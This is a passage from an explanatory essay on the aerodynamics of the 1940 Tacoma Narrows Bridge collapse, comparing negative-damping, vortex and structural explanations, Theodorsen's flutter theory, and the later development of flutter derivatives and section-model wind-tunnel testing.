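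The federal board rejected vortex resonance even for the vertical motion. In a passage that Fuller and colleagues quote, it found no sharp link between wind speed and frequency, and no sign that a stationary deck of this shape sheds alternating vortices. The board thought it more correct to say that the deck's movement set the rhythm of the vortices. But experiments at the University of Washington, reported in 1942, indicated "rather definitely" that vortex shedding caused the motions. Von Kármán's opinion is also unclear. Arioli and Gazzola cite an account in which he was convinced that shed vortices had amplified the twisting, which is hard to reconcile with the report he signed.

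### Negative damping

In *Resonance, Tacoma Narrows bridge failure, and undergraduate physics textbooks* (1991), Billah and Scanlan tried to remove the resonance explanation from physics teaching. They argued that the deck's oscillation was self-excited. The deck took energy from the steady wind at a frequency set by the deck, much as a violin string takes energy from a steadily drawn bow at a frequency set by the string.

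The simplest version follows the twist of one slice of deck. MIT OpenCourseWare's *The Tacoma Narrows Bridge* splits the turning force of the air into a part that depends on the deck's angle and a part that depends on how fast the angle is changing. The first part barely alters the frequency, and without it the equation is

θ″ + (b − a)θ′ + ω²θ = 0

- θ is the angle of the deck from horizontal, θ′ is its rate of change and θ″ is the rate of change of θ′.
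- b is the damping from the structure itself.
- a is the effect of the wind on the damping, which grows with wind speed once the wind is strong enough.
- ω is 2π times the frequency, or 1.26 per second for a cycle of five seconds.

The amplitude of the deck's oscillation is proportional to e^((a − b)t/2), where t is the time in seconds. When the wind makes a larger than b, the damping becomes negative and even a very small twist grows.

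Engineers usually express this as a damping ratio, ζ = (b − a)/(2ω). If ζ is −0.01, each swing is e^(0.02π) times the size of the last, or about 6.5 per cent larger. The twist doubles in ln 2 ÷ 0.02π, or about 11, cycles, which take about 55 seconds. It grows from 1 degree to 45 in about 61 cycles, or five minutes. WSDOT's times allow about four minutes for this growth, so a very small negative damping is enough to account for them.

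The equation stops working once the swings are large. At a constant ζ of −0.01, the twist would have doubled another 60 times between 10:07 and 11:02. Instead, the deck reached roughly its full tilt within minutes and kept twisting for most of an hour, until the repeated strain broke its hangers. The damping must have risen back to about zero once the swings were large, so Fuller and colleagues are misleading when they write that the amplitude increased steadily until the structure failed. Researchers can now measure such changes in damping. *Griffin Plots of vortex-induced vibrations* (2025) extracts damping that varies with amplitude from wind-tunnel tests on a twisting model of a modern two-girder bridge deck.

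There is good evidence for negative damping at Tacoma itself. The federal report included wind-tunnel tests on a model of the deck. According to Green and Unruh's *Tacoma Bridge Failure*, these tests showed that the damping in torsion changed from positive to negative at a critical wind speed, then became more negative in proportion to the wind speed. Resonance, by contrast, would have produced the most motion at one wind speed and less at higher or lower speeds.

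The equation doesn't show where the coefficient a comes from. According to *Vertical and torsional vibrations before the collapse of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge*, the bridge aerodynamicist Larsen complained that Billah and Scanlan had called vortices essential without connecting them to the change of sign in the damping. Vortices can make the damping negative, so the two explanations are compatible. *Experimental Investigation of Skew Wind Effects on Vortex-Induced Vibration* (2025) describes vortex-driven twisting of bridge decks in these terms.

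### How vortices could feed the twist

Larsen (2000), in *Aerodynamics of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge*, proposed a mechanism based on vortices that the deck's own motion creates. Suppose the upwind edge is rising. As the deck passes through level, a vortex forms on top, just behind the upwind girder. The low pressure inside the vortex pulls the upwind edge up, in the direction the edge is already moving. The vortex then drifts downwind across the roadway at about a quarter of the wind speed. Once it has passed the centre line, it pulls up the downwind edge instead.

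A vortex's effect on the deck's motion depends on how long it takes to cross the deck. If it crosses in half a cycle, it reaches the centre line just as the deck reverses and then lifts the downwind edge while that edge is rising, so it adds energy all the way across. If it takes a full cycle, it removes as much energy as it adds, and in slightly weaker winds it removes more than it adds. The critical wind is therefore the one that carries a vortex across the deck in exactly one cycle. Because the vortex moves at a quarter of the wind speed, the critical wind speed is four times the deck's width divided by the period. For a width of 39 feet and a period of five seconds, that is 31 feet per second, or about 21 miles per hour, which Green and Unruh say agrees with the measurements.

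Green and Unruh, two physicists who published their own model in 2006, accepted the outline of Larsen's model but criticised its assumptions that the vortex pulls with constant strength and drifts at constant speed. With those assumptions, the calculated energy supplied in strong winds doesn't match the wind-tunnel data. They thought the approximation probably failed once the wind speed, multiplied by the period of the oscillation and divided by the width of the deck, exceeded 5 or 6. The bridge fell in a wind of 42 miles per hour, for which this number is about 8, so Larsen's simple version is least reliable in those conditions.

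In their account, a region of low pressure opens behind the upwind girder and spreads across the deck as that edge rises. The vortex grows inside this region and only later breaks free. Most of the pull therefore comes early in the cycle, when the deck is turning fastest and the pull adds the most energy. They simulated the flow with more than 100,000 small vortices at a time and got damping similar to the 1941 measurements for winds of up to about 67 miles per hour. In the film, they also found a vortex, made visible by dust from the crumbling concrete, crossing the roadway at about the point in the cycle that their simulation predicts.

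The fit is less impressive than it looks, because the formula has four adjustable parameters and Green and Unruh chose one of them by looking at the simulations. They ran no simulation for more than ten cycles, and they estimated the error at some points to be as high as 30 to 50 per cent. They concede that the formula doesn't match the simulated flow at intermediate wind speeds. Still, their model and Larsen's both explain why the solid girders mattered so much, since the vortices form behind them. Larsen calculated that a change to the cross-section would have made the deck more stable, and Green and Unruh report that perforated girders raised the critical wind speed several times over in Larsen's simulations.

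### Why the twisting started

If the critical wind was only about 21 miles per hour, the deck should have twisted long before November. The ties at mid-span may have prevented it. When the two halves of the span tilt in opposite directions, each main cable has to shift back and forth lengthwise over the middle of the deck, which tight ties prevent. Photographs taken at 9:30 that morning show the ties going slack in turn, and Fuller and colleagues infer that at about 10:00 the band on the north cable began to slide back and forth over about 42 inches. The deck was then free to twist in a wind about twice the critical speed. They add that a storm several nights earlier had probably weakened the bracing under the deck and put extra stress on the ties.

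This explanation adds the aerodynamics to the board's account and fits most of the evidence, but the dates are a weak point. Fuller and colleagues imply that the ties were in place before the bridge opened, while WSDOT says workmen fitted them in October. If WSDOT is right, something else must have kept the deck from twisting all summer.

Witnesses also differ on how suddenly the twisting began. Kenneth Arkin, the chairman of the Toll Bridge Authority, was watching targets on the deck through a surveyor's telescope when those at mid-span swung out of view. Farquharson said that the motion "had shifted almost instantly" from nine or ten waves to two. If the deck went from 1 degree to 35 within two cycles, ζ would have to be about −0.28, which is hard to believe because it is 28 times the value in the worked case. A slipping band might have jerked the deck straight into a twist of about 10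 degrees, and with a ζ of −0.01 the twist would then have reached 35 degrees in only two more minutes. In WSDOT's account the motion built up over four minutes, which could have happened without a jerk.

Arioli and Gazzola think the cause lay in the structure. They modelled the bridge with no wind and no damping. As the deck moves up and down, it changes the forces in the cables and therefore the bridge's resistance to twisting. Regular changes in that resistance can amplify a tiny twist, much as a child makes a swing go higher by standing and squatting in time with it. In their calculations, small vertical waves are stable, but above a certain size they become unstable and pass energy into twisting. The threshold depends on the shape of the wave. It is 10 metres from crest to trough for two half-waves, 3.8 metres for nine and 3.3 metres for ten. That could explain why the bridge survived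 larger, slower waves in earlier months and then twisted during smaller, faster ones.

Arioli and Gazzola say these thresholds are consistent with the motion on the last morning, which they put at about 4 metres. But Farquharson recorded 3 feet (0.9 metres), and the largest vertical wave in Fuller and colleagues' account was 5 feet (1.5 metres), both well below the thresholds.

Energy is a second difficulty. With Arioli and Gazzola's masses, vertical waves of 3 feet at 38 cycles a minute hold roughly 6 megajoules, while twisting through 35 to 45 degrees at 12 cycles a minute takes between 20 and 33 megajoules. The waves could have set off the twisting, but most of its energy must have come from the wind. This doesn't necessarily contradict Arioli and Gazzola, who claim to explain only how the twisting began and name the behaviour of the air after that point as the next thing to add.

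Green and Unruh had objected more broadly to an earlier structural model by the mathematician P. J. McKenna, in which the deck jumps to a larger motion when its hangers go slack. They wrote that every suspension bridge has such non-linear behaviour, so the theory has to explain why other bridges stay steady in stronger winds. In the aerodynamic accounts, Tacoma's solid girders could at least explain the difference.

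McKenna fairly objects in return, as Arioli and Gazzola report, that Billah and Scanlan explained how small twists grow, whereas people saw large vertical waves turn suddenly into large twists. Scanlan himself had written in 1978 that the bridge withstood the wind for hours until "some fortuitous condition" tipped it into twisting. *Nonlinearity in oscillating bridges* (2013) still found no plausible explanation for the change, and Cheruku called it "not well understood" in 2018. Better computer models may not settle the matter, because the wind reading of 42 miles per hour was taken before the twisting began and nobody measured the air pressure on the deck that morning. Researchers can test a new theory only against the film and a handful of eyewitness accounts.

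## Could the flutter theory of 1940 have predicted the collapse?

By 1940 aircraft engineers had been studying flutter for 24 years and could calculate the speed at which a simple wing would begin to flutter. This calculation would not have predicted the collapse of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge, because it was for thin wings and described a different motion from the one that destroyed the deck. The bridge's designers would have gained more from the way aircraft engineers investigated flutter than from the formula.

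### How aircraft engineers learned about flutter

*A Historical Overview of Flight Flutter Testing* (Kehoe, 1995) dates the first recorded case of flutter to 1916, in a British bomber, the Handley Page O/400. At certain speeds its tail rolled up to 15 degrees each way. According to Kitplanes' *Wind Tunnel* column, F. W. Lanchester, who investigated the problem, gathered that the pilots found it terrifying. The bomber's left and right elevators, the hinged surfaces that raise or lower the nose, had separate control cables. When the fuselage twisted, the elevators lagged behind the tail, one swinging up and the other down, and the air then pushed the tail in the direction it was already rolling. Engineers cured the problem by joining the two elevators with a stiff tube. Leonard Bairstow and Arthur Fage wrote the second part of Lanchester's report, on how the tail and body oscillate in flight.

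Ailerons, the hinged surfaces on the wings, caused similar trouble during the First World War. An aileron whose weight lies behind its hinge lags when the wing moves. A. G. von Baumhauer and C. Koning proposed a mass balance, a weight that brings the aileron's centre of gravity onto the hinge line so that the aileron no longer swings. In *Aeroplane Wing Flutter*, Frazer (1929) believed that their 1923 paper began the theory of wing oscillations. If so, the theory began seven years after the accidents and the first cure.

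The tail of the US Navy's MO-1 monoplane shook about six times a second. According to *A Study of Wing Flutter* (Zahm and Bear, 1928), the Navy's investigators first suspected rough air from the wings. Wind tunnel tests in 1925 showed rough air behind the wings of an MO-1 model, but the wake was at least as rough behind a model of a Fokker aircraft that had given good service. With its elevators fixed, the MO-1 model's tail never oscillated violently, even on a very flexible mounting. The tail rolled violently when the elevators could swing freely, and the rolling stopped when they were linked together. The investigators concluded that the real tail was too flexible and that its own motion was drawing energy from the air.

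Wings began to flutter more often from about 1925, as aircraft became faster and designers gave up external bracing wires. R. A. Frazer and W. J. Duncan published a British study of wing flutter in 1928, and Birnbaum and Wagner in Germany worked on the forces on a moving wing. In 1934 Theodore Theodorsen, of the US National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), solved the flutter problem exactly for an idealised wing, and NACA published the solution as *General Theory of Aerodynamic Instability and the Mechanism of Flutter* (1935). Theodorsen began with the physics of the airflow and used experiments largely to check his results.

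Aircraft engineers still didn't trust theory alone. Theodorsen and Garrick (1940), in *Mechanism of Flutter*, wrote that a calculation for a wing with an aileron needed about a dozen quantities, and that finding them was perhaps the hardest step. For tails, they expected engineers to need flight tests as a final check for some time. Those tests were dangerous. From 1935 the German engineer von Schlippe shook aircraft in flight at increasing speeds and watched for a rise in the response, which would warn of flutter. The method worked until 1938, when a Junkers Ju 90 fluttered and crashed during tests. Kehoe gives inadequate shaking and recording equipment as the probable causes.

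### How bending and twisting combine

In classical flutter, a wing moves up and down and twists at the same frequency, but the two motions are out of step. Suppose the wing's height is Z sin ωt and its twist is A sin(ωt + φ), where φ is how far the twist runs ahead. Twisting the nose up adds lift in proportion to the angle, q for each radian. Over one cycle the extra lift does work of

πqAZ sin φ

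If the motions are in step, φ is zero and the air does no net work, because the extra lift helps the wing rise to its highest point and then resists it equally on the way back. The air adds the most energy when the twist is a quarter of a cycle ahead, because the nose is then up during the whole rise and down during the whole descent, so the extra lift always pushes in the direction of motion.

The up-and-down motion also loses energy to the air. A rising wing meets the air at a slightly lower angle, which reduces its lift, and a falling wing meets it at a higher angle. This removes πqωZ²/v in each cycle, where v is the airspeed. The gain is larger than the loss when

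A sin φ > ωZ/v

The twist needed to sustain the oscillation decreases as the airspeed rises. With the best timing, a wing that moves 0.1 metres either way five times a second needs a twist of 3.6 degrees at 50 metres per second, but only 1.8 degrees at 100. Friction in the structure and the air's resistance to twisting increase the twist needed. At the critical speed, the wing gains as much energy as it loses, and above that speed the oscillation grows.

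Bending and twisting normally have different natural frequencies, but wind brings these frequencies closer together. When a wing twists, the resulting lift acts about a quarter of the way back from the leading edge. If the wing twists about its middle, this lift twists it further, which counteracts some of the structure's stiffness and lowers the twisting frequency. As the wind speed rises, the twisting frequency falls towards the bending frequency, until the two motions can continue together at a single frequency with the delay between them that flutter requires.

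### Theodorsen's calculation

For a wing whose centre of gravity and twisting axis are both at the middle of its width, and whose aileron is fixed, Theodorsen's equations reduce to

m(h″ + ωh²h) = −πρb²(h″ + vα′) − 2πρvb·C(k)·w

I(α″ + ωα²α) = −πρb³(vα′/2 + bα″/8) + πρvb²·C(k)·w

w = vα + h′ + bα′/2

- h is the downward movement and α the nose-up twist. One dash marks a rate of change, and two dashes mark an acceleration.
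- m is the mass per unit length, and I is the corresponding resistance to angular acceleration.
- ωh and ωα are 2π times the natural frequencies of bending and twisting.
- ρ is the density of air, b is half the wing's width from front to back, and v is the airspeed.
- k is ωb/v, called the reduced frequency, where ω is 2π times the frequency of the flutter.

The terms without C(k) come from the air that the wing pushes aside as it moves. The terms with C(k) come from ordinary lift. Each change in lift leaves a swirl in the wake, and these swirls weaken and delay the next change. C(k) is a complex number, F + iG, that describes both the weakening and the delay. For very slow motion it is 1, meaning full lift with no delay. At k = 0.2 it is about 0.73 − 0.19i, so the lift reaches about three-quarters of its steady value and lags by about 15 degrees.

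To find the flutter speed, an engineer could follow these steps:

1. Assume that both motions are sine waves of constant size, which is the borderline between dying out and growing. The two equations then become algebraic.
2. Combine them into a single condition for the motion to continue, by setting their determinant to zero. The condition has a real and an imaginary part, and both must equal zero.
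3. Choose a value of k and find the frequency that satisfies each part. Repeat for other values until both parts give the same frequency.
4. Calculate the speed from v = ωb/k.

A bridge designer's office could have done the arithmetic. Theodorsen included tables of the necessary functions for readers who wanted only the numbers, and people did the original calculations with slide rules and mechanical calculators. Perry (2019) repeated those calculations in *Theodorsen's and Garrick's Computational Aeroelasticity, Revisited* and called the theory flawless, though the worked examples contained numerical errors.

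### Tacoma as a flat plate

Tacoma's deck was 39 feet wide and weighed 5,700 pounds per foot. With these values, Fuller and Zollman's radius of gyration of 4.8 metres, and frequencies of 8 cycles a minute in bending and 12 in twisting, Theodorsen's equations give a critical wind speed of about 66 miles per hour. Flutter begins where the real and imaginary parts of the flutter condition give the same value of (ωα/ω)², the squared ratio of the twisting frequency to the flutter frequency. At a reduced frequency k of 0.20, the real part gives 1.46 and the imaginary part 1.41. At k = 0.24, they give 1.31 and 1.38. They agree at k = 0.21, where the deck would flutter at about 10 cycles a minute.

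The answer depends heavily on the twisting frequency. Fuller and Zollman's spring model gives 10 cycles a minute rather than 12, and with that figure the critical speed falls to about 44 miles per hour. A shorter formula by Yves Rocard, which *On the variation of longitudinal and torsional frequencies in a partially hinged rectangular plate* (2016) reproduces, makes the reason easier to see:

V² = [2r²b²/(2r² + b²)] × (M/M0) × (ωα² − ωh²)

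Here V is the critical speed, r is the radius of gyration, M is the deck's mass per unit length and M0 is the mass of the air in a square column as wide as the deck. Since the speed depends on the difference between the squared frequencies, a modest error in one of them matters a great deal when the two are close. For Tacoma, the formula gives the same 66 and 44 miles per hour as the full calculation. (Engineers disagree about the constant in formulas of this type, because they usually take it from wind-tunnel tests.)

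| Source of figure | Wind speed (mph) |
|---|---|
| Theodorsen's equations, twisting at 12 cycles a minute | 66 |
| Theodorsen's equations, twisting at 10 cycles a minute | 44 |
| Published result from Rocard's formula | 47 |
| Computer simulation of the real deck's shape | 19–21 |
| Measured wind on the morning of the collapse | 42 |

The flat-plate results are two to three times higher than the real deck's critical speed. The published result, in *Nonlinearity in oscillating bridges*, is 47 miles per hour, which is close to the wind speed of 42 miles per hour on the morning of the collapse. But the deck's critical speed was only about 20 miles per hour, based on the simulation in *Vertical and torsional vibrations before the collapse of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge*, which gives a value between 3.56 and 4 times the twisting frequency multiplied by the deck's width.

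Theodorsen's equations also describe the wrong motion. For Tacoma, they predict flutter in which the centre line of the road rises and falls further than the twist alone moves the edges. On 7 November the centre line hardly moved while the deck twisted, so the motion was largely in what engineers call a single degree of freedom. Theodorsen had ruled this out at the start of his 1935 report, writing that flutter needs at least two degrees of freedom because the air would damp out a vibration in only one.

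For a thin plate that twists about its middle, this follows from the equations. If h is zero, the air contributes a damping ratio of

ζ = (πρb⁴/2I) × [(1 − F)/2k − G/k²]

F is always less than 1 for a moving wing, and G is always negative, so ζ is positive at every wind speed. For Tacoma in a 42-mile-per-hour wind, ζ is about 0.019, which would halve a twist in six cycles, or half a minute. The actual twist grew to its full size within minutes, so the theory gives the wrong sign for the damping of the motion that destroyed the bridge.

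The error comes from Theodorsen's use of potential flow, in which air has no friction and follows the surface of the wing, and from his assumption that the air leaves the back edge smoothly. He wrote that "no particular type or shape of airfoil shall be of concern" and left the effects of shape to later research. That was reasonable for thin wings at small angles, but Tacoma's cross-section was a squat H, and vortices formed behind its upwind girder. Starossek and Starossek (2021), in *Flutter analysis methods for bridges stabilized with eccentric wings*, consider Theodorsen's functions fairly accurate only for sufficiently streamlined decks, and they treat the first Tacoma bridge as a case of twisting alone.

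Engineers made this mistake even after the collapse. In 1948 Friedrich Bleich of Columbia University published an analysis based on Theodorsen's theory, which Scanlan (2002), in *Observations on Low-Speed Aeroelasticity*, called "clearly misapplied" to Tacoma. But Bleich's title refers to bridges with stiffening trusses, and a thin roadway on an open truss is closer to a flat plate than Tacoma's deck was.

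A wrong calculation might still have saved the bridge. A designer who found a critical speed of 44 miles per hour in 1938 would have struggled to defend the design, since winds of over 50 miles per hour crossed the Narrows in the autumn of 1940 alone. Even with a result of 66 miles per hour, the designer would have had reason to ask how often such a gale might blow there. The natural remedy, making the deck stiffer in twisting, would have helped. But the designer would have needed the twisting frequency first, and Melan's equation left twisting out. The calculation also would have given no reason to suspect the solid girders, because Theodorsen's equations include the deck's width, mass and stiffness but not its shape.

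### What the designers could have borrowed

The idea of self-excited motion applies to blunt shapes as well as thin wings, and some engineers had already used it that way. Zahm and Bear noted that struts with square, triangular or semicircular sections could spin in either direction in a steady wind, and they thought that surfaces which did this were prone to sustained oscillation on a flexible mounting.

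J. P. Den Hartog came closer still in 1932, with a paper on electrical transmission lines that swing up and down when coated in ice. When a wire moves downwards, the wind meets it slightly from below. On a wing this adds lift and resists the motion, but on some ice-coated shapes the lift falls as the angle increases, so the air pushes the wire further down. Den Hartog's rule covers up-and-down motion rather than twisting, so it wouldn't have predicted the final collapse either. Still, by 1932 an engineer outside aviation could explain how a steady wind makes a blunt object oscillate with only one degree of freedom.

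Bridge designers could also have copied the practice of testing models in wind. Testing an H-shaped model in a wind tunnel doesn't require a formula for the airflow, because the air exerts the correct forces, apart from errors due to the small scale. The tests in the 1941 federal report, which Scanlan credits to Professor Dunn of the California Institute of Technology, found that the damping in twisting became negative. The board submitted its report less than five months after the collapse. Its members knew which motion to look for, but Farquharson had also seen a model twist before the bridge did. Testing a section of the deck before construction would therefore have had a good chance of revealing the danger, provided the model was free to twist.

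The comparison with the MO-1 reflects poorly on the bridge engineers. Fifteen years before the Tacoma Narrows bridge opened, the Navy's investigators tested their first explanation in a wind tunnel four feet square and rejected it. Bridge engineers also had cases to compare, since Moisseiff knew of two other recent bridges that moved in the wind.

### Why they did not borrow it

Aircraft and bridge engineers mostly read different journals. Theodorsen's work appeared in NACA reports, and Frazer and Duncan published with Britain's Aeronautical Research Committee. Bridge designers ordinarily had no reason to read either.

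But separate journals can't be the whole explanation. W. W. Pagon's 1934 and 1935 series on aerodynamics appeared in *Engineering News-Record*, which bridge engineers read. The eight titles listed by Linda Hall Library include articles on vibration in tall chimneys, drag coefficients from wind-tunnel tests, and vortices and turbulence, but none mentions flutter or suspension bridges, so readers would have had to make that connection themselves. Von Kármán was an authority on airflow and also knew Melan's equation, but he seems to have given no public warning about slender bridges before Tacoma fell. Even he may not have connected the two subjects, so more reading alone might not have been enough for Moisseiff.

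Tacoma passed the usual wind check, which was for a steady sideways pressure. The rules did not require engineers to work out how the deck's motion would change the force of the wind, so designers had little reason to do so. An aerodynamicist who read the finished calculations would have found no mistakes in them, but would have seen that they left out this effect.

Many engineers also believed that large bridges were too heavy for the wind to move much, and they were partly right. In Rocard's formula, doubling the weight while keeping the frequencies the same raises the critical speed by about 40 per cent. But the reviewers of 1938 compared the dead load with the traffic, while the relevant comparison for flutter is between the deck and the air around it. Tacoma's deck was about 49 times as heavy as the column of air in the formula, close to the value of 50 that *On the variation of longitudinal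 and torsional frequencies* gives for common bridges. The deck was light, but it was also narrow, which made the column of air smaller. Tacoma was therefore not unusually light by this measure, and its weight did not prevent the collapse.

Aircraft and bridge engineers also learned different things from experience. Aircraft became faster every few years, and when one fluttered, the pilot noticed at once and engineers had to fix the design before continuing with it. Long suspension bridges were rare, and none of the major ones had failed since 1889. Bridge engineers had some practical knowledge of wind before then. American Scientist's *Errors Bridge Centuries* describes how Washington Roebling added diagonal stays in 1870 while rebuilding a bridge that a windstorm had destroyed. But an engineer could copy the stays, or leave them out as old-fashioned, without knowing what they were for.

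In his memoir *The Wind and Beyond*, von Kármán recalled that the bridge engineers he dealt with after the collapse still thought mainly in terms of static forces and couldn't see how the science of something as small and unstable as an aircraft wing could apply to a huge, solid bridge. This explanation agrees with the design rules and the 1938 reviews, but it gives only his side and flatters his own profession. The book, written with Lee Edson, came out in 1967, 27 years after the collapse and four years after von Kármán's death, and the Online Archive of California's *Von Kármán (Theodore) Papers, 1871-1963* calls it "semi-autobiographical". It is better evidence of how von Kármán remembered the disagreement than of what Ammann or Woodruff thought. Both signed the 1941 report with its wind-tunnel results, so by then they had at least accepted that a bridge could be tested like a wing.

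## How did engineers learn to predict what wind does to a bridge?

Within about fifteen years of the collapse, engineers had stiffened two famous bridges of the 1930s and opened a new bridge at Tacoma with a much deeper deck, all before anyone could reliably calculate the wind speed at which a new deck would begin to flutter. Around 1970 they learned to combine wind-tunnel measurements with calculation. By then designers had begun to make decks thin again, using a different shape.

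### Stiffer decks

The Bronx-Whitestone Bridge had solid girders like Tacoma's and was already moving in the wind. Its owners added diagonal stays, and in 1946 they built trusses 14 feet deep on top of the girders.

In December 1951 a gale of 69 miles per hour shook the Golden Gate Bridge so badly that the authorities closed it for three hours. The bridge had seemed safer than Tacoma Narrows because it was heavier and had open trusses 25 feet deep. But its two side trusses and the bracing at road level formed a channel with an open bottom, which twists easily, like a shoebox without its lid. Engineers closed the bottom with a horizontal truss in about 1955. Scanlan wrote in 2002 that the bridge's stability was still only marginally acceptable. Eldridge's 25-foot trusses might well have survived the 42-mile-per-hour wind at Tacoma, but the Golden Gate's movement in 1951 suggests that depth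 alone would not have protected them in a stronger gale.

The second Tacoma Narrows Bridge opened in October 1950 with the same main span as the first, 2,800 feet. Its trusses were 33 feet deep and 60 feet apart, so the ratio of depth to span rose from 1:350 to 1:85, and the ratio of width to span from 1:72 to 1:47. Wind could pass through the open trusses, and steel grates between the traffic lanes let air through the deck.

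### Testing one design at a time

F. Bert Farquharson, who had filmed the first bridge on the morning it collapsed, continued his wind-tunnel work at the University of Washington. For the replacement, he tested a 1:50 model of the whole bridge; the model was about 100 feet long. The university published his results in five parts between 1949 and 1954, including a chapter by von Kármán and Louis Dunn on their tests in California. The Federal Highway Administration's *State-of-the-Art Methods for Calculating Flutter* (1981), by Robert Scanlan, credits this work with diagnosing the faults of the old design and producing a stable new one.

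Other laboratories mostly used section models, which reproduce a short length of deck and are cheaper than a model of the whole bridge. They can also be built at a larger scale, which makes details such as railings more accurate. Christopher Scruton tested decks at Britain's National Physical Laboratory and published results for a proposed Severn Bridge in 1952. In the United States, George Vincent designed a wind tunnel for the government's highway research station in Virginia.

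A small model can represent a large bridge if both have the same reduced speed, U/(NB), where U is the wind speed, N the frequency of the oscillation and B the width of the deck. This number is the distance the wind travels during one oscillation, measured in deck widths. Suppose a deck 100 feet wide twists once every five seconds, and its 1:50 model, 2 feet wide, twists twice a second. A wind of 28 feet per second in the tunnel then corresponds to a wind of 140 feet per second at the bridge.

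In the 1950s engineers built models with a bridge's weight, stiffness and damping to scale, and increased the wind until the model became unstable. This showed whether that particular design was safe, so if the designers later changed the weight or stiffness, they might have to test it again.

In 1948 Friedrich Bleich tried to calculate what wind does to a bridge, using Theodorsen's wing theory. He rightly treated the air forces as a result of the deck's own motion and solved for the wind speed at which the oscillation would sustain itself, and later engineers kept that procedure. But he used the forces on a thin wing, and Scanlan, in *Modern Approaches to Solution of the Wind Problems of Long Span Bridges*, called their use for bridge decks incorrect. Unlike a thin wing, many bridge decks lose their damping in twist as the wind rises.

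### Flutter derivatives

Scanlan and Tomko (1971) kept the form of the wing equations but replaced the theoretical forces with measured ones. They published a short catalogue of coefficients, now called flutter derivatives, for a range of deck shapes. In the version that Scanlan used in 1981, the lift L and the twisting force M on each foot of deck are

L = ρU²B × [K·H1*·h′/U + K·H2*·Bα′/U + K²·H3*·α]

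M = ρU²B² × [K·A1*·h′/U + K·A2*·Bα′/U + K²·A3*·α]

- ρ is the density of air.
- h is the deck's vertical movement and α its angle of twist. A dash marks a rate of change.
- K is Bω/U, where ω is 2π times the frequency. It equals 2π divided by the reduced speed.
- H1* to H3* and A1* to A3* are the flutter derivatives. They are plain numbers that depend on the deck's shape and the reduced speed.

Each term is a coefficient multiplied by one of the deck's motions. A2*, for example, gives the part of the twisting force that is proportional to how fast the deck is twisting. This force opposes the motion and damps it if A2* is negative, but if A2* is positive, it pushes the deck in the direction it is already turning and adds energy.

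For a deck that only twists, the total damping ratio is

ζ − ρB⁴·A2*/(2I)

where ζ is the damping ratio of the structure itself and I is the deck's resistance to angular acceleration, per foot of length. The wind begins to feed the motion when A2* passes through zero. The oscillation starts to grow at a slightly higher speed, when the energy from the wind exceeds what the structure can absorb:

A2* = 2ζI/(ρB⁴)

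Researchers in Japan were extending flutter theory to bridges before 1971, although Cheruku describes little such work. At a conference in Lisbon in 1966, Ukeguchi, Sakata and Nishitani presented a way to measure flutter derivatives. They used a machine to move a model through set oscillations in the wind while a dummy model moved outside the airstream. Subtracting the forces on the dummy removed the effect of inertia and left only the force of the air. Scanlan's students used a simpler method that needed much less equipment, in which the model swings freely on springs.

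### Testing a section model

To measure A2* with a freely swinging model, an engineer could follow these steps:

1. Build a rigid copy of a short length of deck, usually at a scale between 1:25 and 1:100, including its railings and barriers.
2. Hang it in the tunnel on springs that let it twist. Keep the springs out of the airflow.
3. Twist the model in still air, let go, and measure the frequency and how quickly the motion dies away. This gives the model's own damping ratio.
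4. Repeat the release in a steady wind and measure the damping ratio again.
5. Subtract the second ratio from the first and multiply the difference by 2I/(ρB⁴), using the model's own values. The result is A2* at that reduced speed.
6. Increase the wind and repeat, then plot A2* against reduced speed. Do the same with the deck tilted a few degrees each way, since natural wind is not always level.

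Suppose 2I/(ρB⁴) is 7.2 for the model and its damping ratio in still air is 0.010. If the ratio rises to 0.015 in a light wind, A2* is −0.036 and the air is damping the motion. If the ratio falls to 0.003 in a stronger wind, A2* is +0.05 and the wind is reducing the damping. The model still comes to rest, but only because its own damping is greater than the reduction. The engineer can therefore detect the loss of damping before the model becomes unstable.

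The model's weight and stiffness no longer have to match the bridge's, because the coefficients describe only the effect of the bridge's shape. The engineer can put the real bridge's properties into the equations later, and change them without repeating the wind tunnel tests.

### Estimating a critical wind speed

The Federal Highway Administration report works through a deck 100 feet wide that twists 0.2 times a second. Its value of I is 857,000 pound-seconds squared, its damping ratio is 0.01 and the air density is 0.002378 slugs per cubic foot. The critical value of A2* is

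2 × 0.01 × 857,000 ÷ (0.002378 × 100⁴) = 0.072

On the measured curve for this shape, A2* reaches 0.072 at a reduced speed of 7.1. The critical wind speed is therefore 7.1 × 0.2 × 100, or 142 feet per second, which is about 97 miles per hour.

If the designers made the deck stiff enough to double its twisting frequency, the critical speed would also double, because neither the moment of inertia I nor the critical A2* would change. The damping ratio matters less than the formula suggests. Scanlan found in 1976 that an estimate between 1 and 5 per cent was good enough, presumably because A2* often rises quickly once it becomes positive.

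The report's second example has the same width, inertia, damping and twisting frequency as the first, but a shape for which A2* stays negative, so the deck can't flutter by twisting alone. It can still flutter like a wing, by bending and twisting together. The engineer needs all six coefficients to find the wind speed at which this happens, which is about 130 miles per hour, a third higher than for the first shape. A deck with the cross-section of the first Tacoma bridge becomes unstable at a reduced speed of about 4, so on the bridge in these examples it would flutter at only about 55 miles per hour. These large differences come from the shape of the deck.

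There is some good evidence that the method works for whole bridges. Scanlan reports that two separate groups predicted the response of a 1:100 model of Japan's Akashi-Kaikyo Bridge to well within 10 per cent. This supports using measurements from a short section to predict how a full span will behave, but both the prediction and the check used small models.

### Thin decks again

The Severn Bridge, between England and Wales, opened in 1966, five years before Scanlan and Tomko's paper. Its designers relied on wind-tunnel tests of complete deck shapes. They made the deck a hollow steel box 10 feet deep, with tapered edges so that air could pass over and under it without forming large vortices. The main span was 3,240 feet, which gave a depth-to-span ratio of 1:324, close to Tacoma's 1:350. The closed box also gave the deck the stiffness it needed, because it resists twisting much better than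 two separate girders.

Moisseiff's generation was therefore right to think that a long span could have a shallow deck. The Severn Bridge needed less steel than a truss bridge of the same length. Because its deck was so light, the designers hung it from sloping hangers to add damping, but these suffered metal fatigue under traffic much sooner than expected. Engineers replaced them during strengthening work in the 1980s and early 1990s.

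Owners also began to improve the shape of older bridges. In the early 2000s, the Bronx-Whitestone's owners removed the 1946 trusses and fitted wedge-shaped fibreglass fairings to the girders, which made the suspended structure much lighter. Raggett and Scanlan had shown in the early 1990s that fairings on the Golden Gate's deck and railings could substantially raise its flutter speed.

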